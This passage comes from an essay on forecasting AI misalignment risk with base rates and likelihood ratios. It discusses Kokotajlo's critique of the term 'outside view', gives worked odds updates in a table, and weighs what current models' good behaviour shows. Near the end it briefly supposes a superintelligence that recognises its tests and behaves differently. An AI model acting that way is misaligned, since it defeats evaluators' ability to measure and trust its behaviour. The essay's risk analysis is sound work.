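In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo thought that people were using "outside view" for almost anything, including trends, expert opinion, intuition and the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were trusting the other methods because experiments had supported the use of reference classes. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

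One critic replied that people usually make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would fix much of the problem. The critic also worried that people who gave up weak outside views would replace them with worse inside views. Another reader doubted there was a sharp line between a reference class and an analogy, since even using the last ten years to predict the next one takes judgment.

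Saying whether an argument uses an analogy or a base rate still seems useful for alignment, because it shows how little data some comparisons contain. "The steam engine shows that alignment will be manageable" is an analogy based on a single case. "18 of 40 maiden flights failed" is a base rate, although applying it to AI is also an analogy.

Kokotajlo also objected to mixing inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition. The launch example has a similar weakness, since the data don't determine whether w should be 25% or 75%. Reporting the whole range keeps readers from mistaking 28% for a measurement, but it doesn't solve this problem.

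### When the details should win

Some forecasters hardly adjust the base rate. A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2015) said he had never lost a public bet on the blog, which he credited to trusting long-run trends over the latest news. In 2009, soon after the Democrats' big election win, he bet that the Republicans would regain control of a branch of government by 2017, and he won in 2010. His record is a good argument for using base rates in politics, where elections are regular, although being able to choose his bets weakens it.

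When the details justify an adjustment, its size should depend on how much more likely the evidence is before one outcome, failure or success, than before the other. For example, a warning sign that is three times as likely before a failure as before a success triples the odds of failure.

| Starting risk | After evidence three times as likely before a success | After evidence three times as likely before a failure |
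|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 25% |
| 28% | 11% | 53% |
| 45% | 21% | 71% |

The good behaviour of current models is probably weaker evidence than this. Jan Leike agrees with Hubinger that researchers are still working "on easy mode", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Suppose there is a 95% chance of seeing today's good behaviour if a much stronger model will turn out aligned, and an 80% chance if it won't. Seeing that behaviour then lowers a 28% risk of misalignment only to about 25%. Anyone arguing for a bigger reduction has to explain why current models would probably have behaved worse if the stronger one were going to turn out misaligned.

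Inside evidence should override the base rate when it shows that the usual causes of failure are absent, or that a new one is present. Fermi had good reason to ignore any general failure rate for new machines, because he could measure how close his reactor was to running out of control. A rocket engineer who finds a cracked fuel tank should not be reassured by a 10% failure rate. Such evidence needs more than confidence behind it; it needs a theory or a record of successful predictions.

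There is also more reason to override the base rate when the new case differs from every member of the reference class in a way that affects the outcome. A superintelligence that could recognise its tests would differ from every rocket in this way. That difference would make the base rate weaker evidence, but we would still need other evidence to say how large the risk is.

Moving far from a 28% chance of failure takes strong evidence in either direction. To move to 1%, an optimist needs evidence about 38 times as likely before a success as before a failure. A safety test would provide this if it passed every sound system and only one unsound system in 38. To move to 95%, a pessimist needs evidence about 50 times as likely before a failure as before a success. An argument that a system might fail in some new way is much weaker evidence than that, unless it also shows that developers are unlikely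 to find and fix the problem first.
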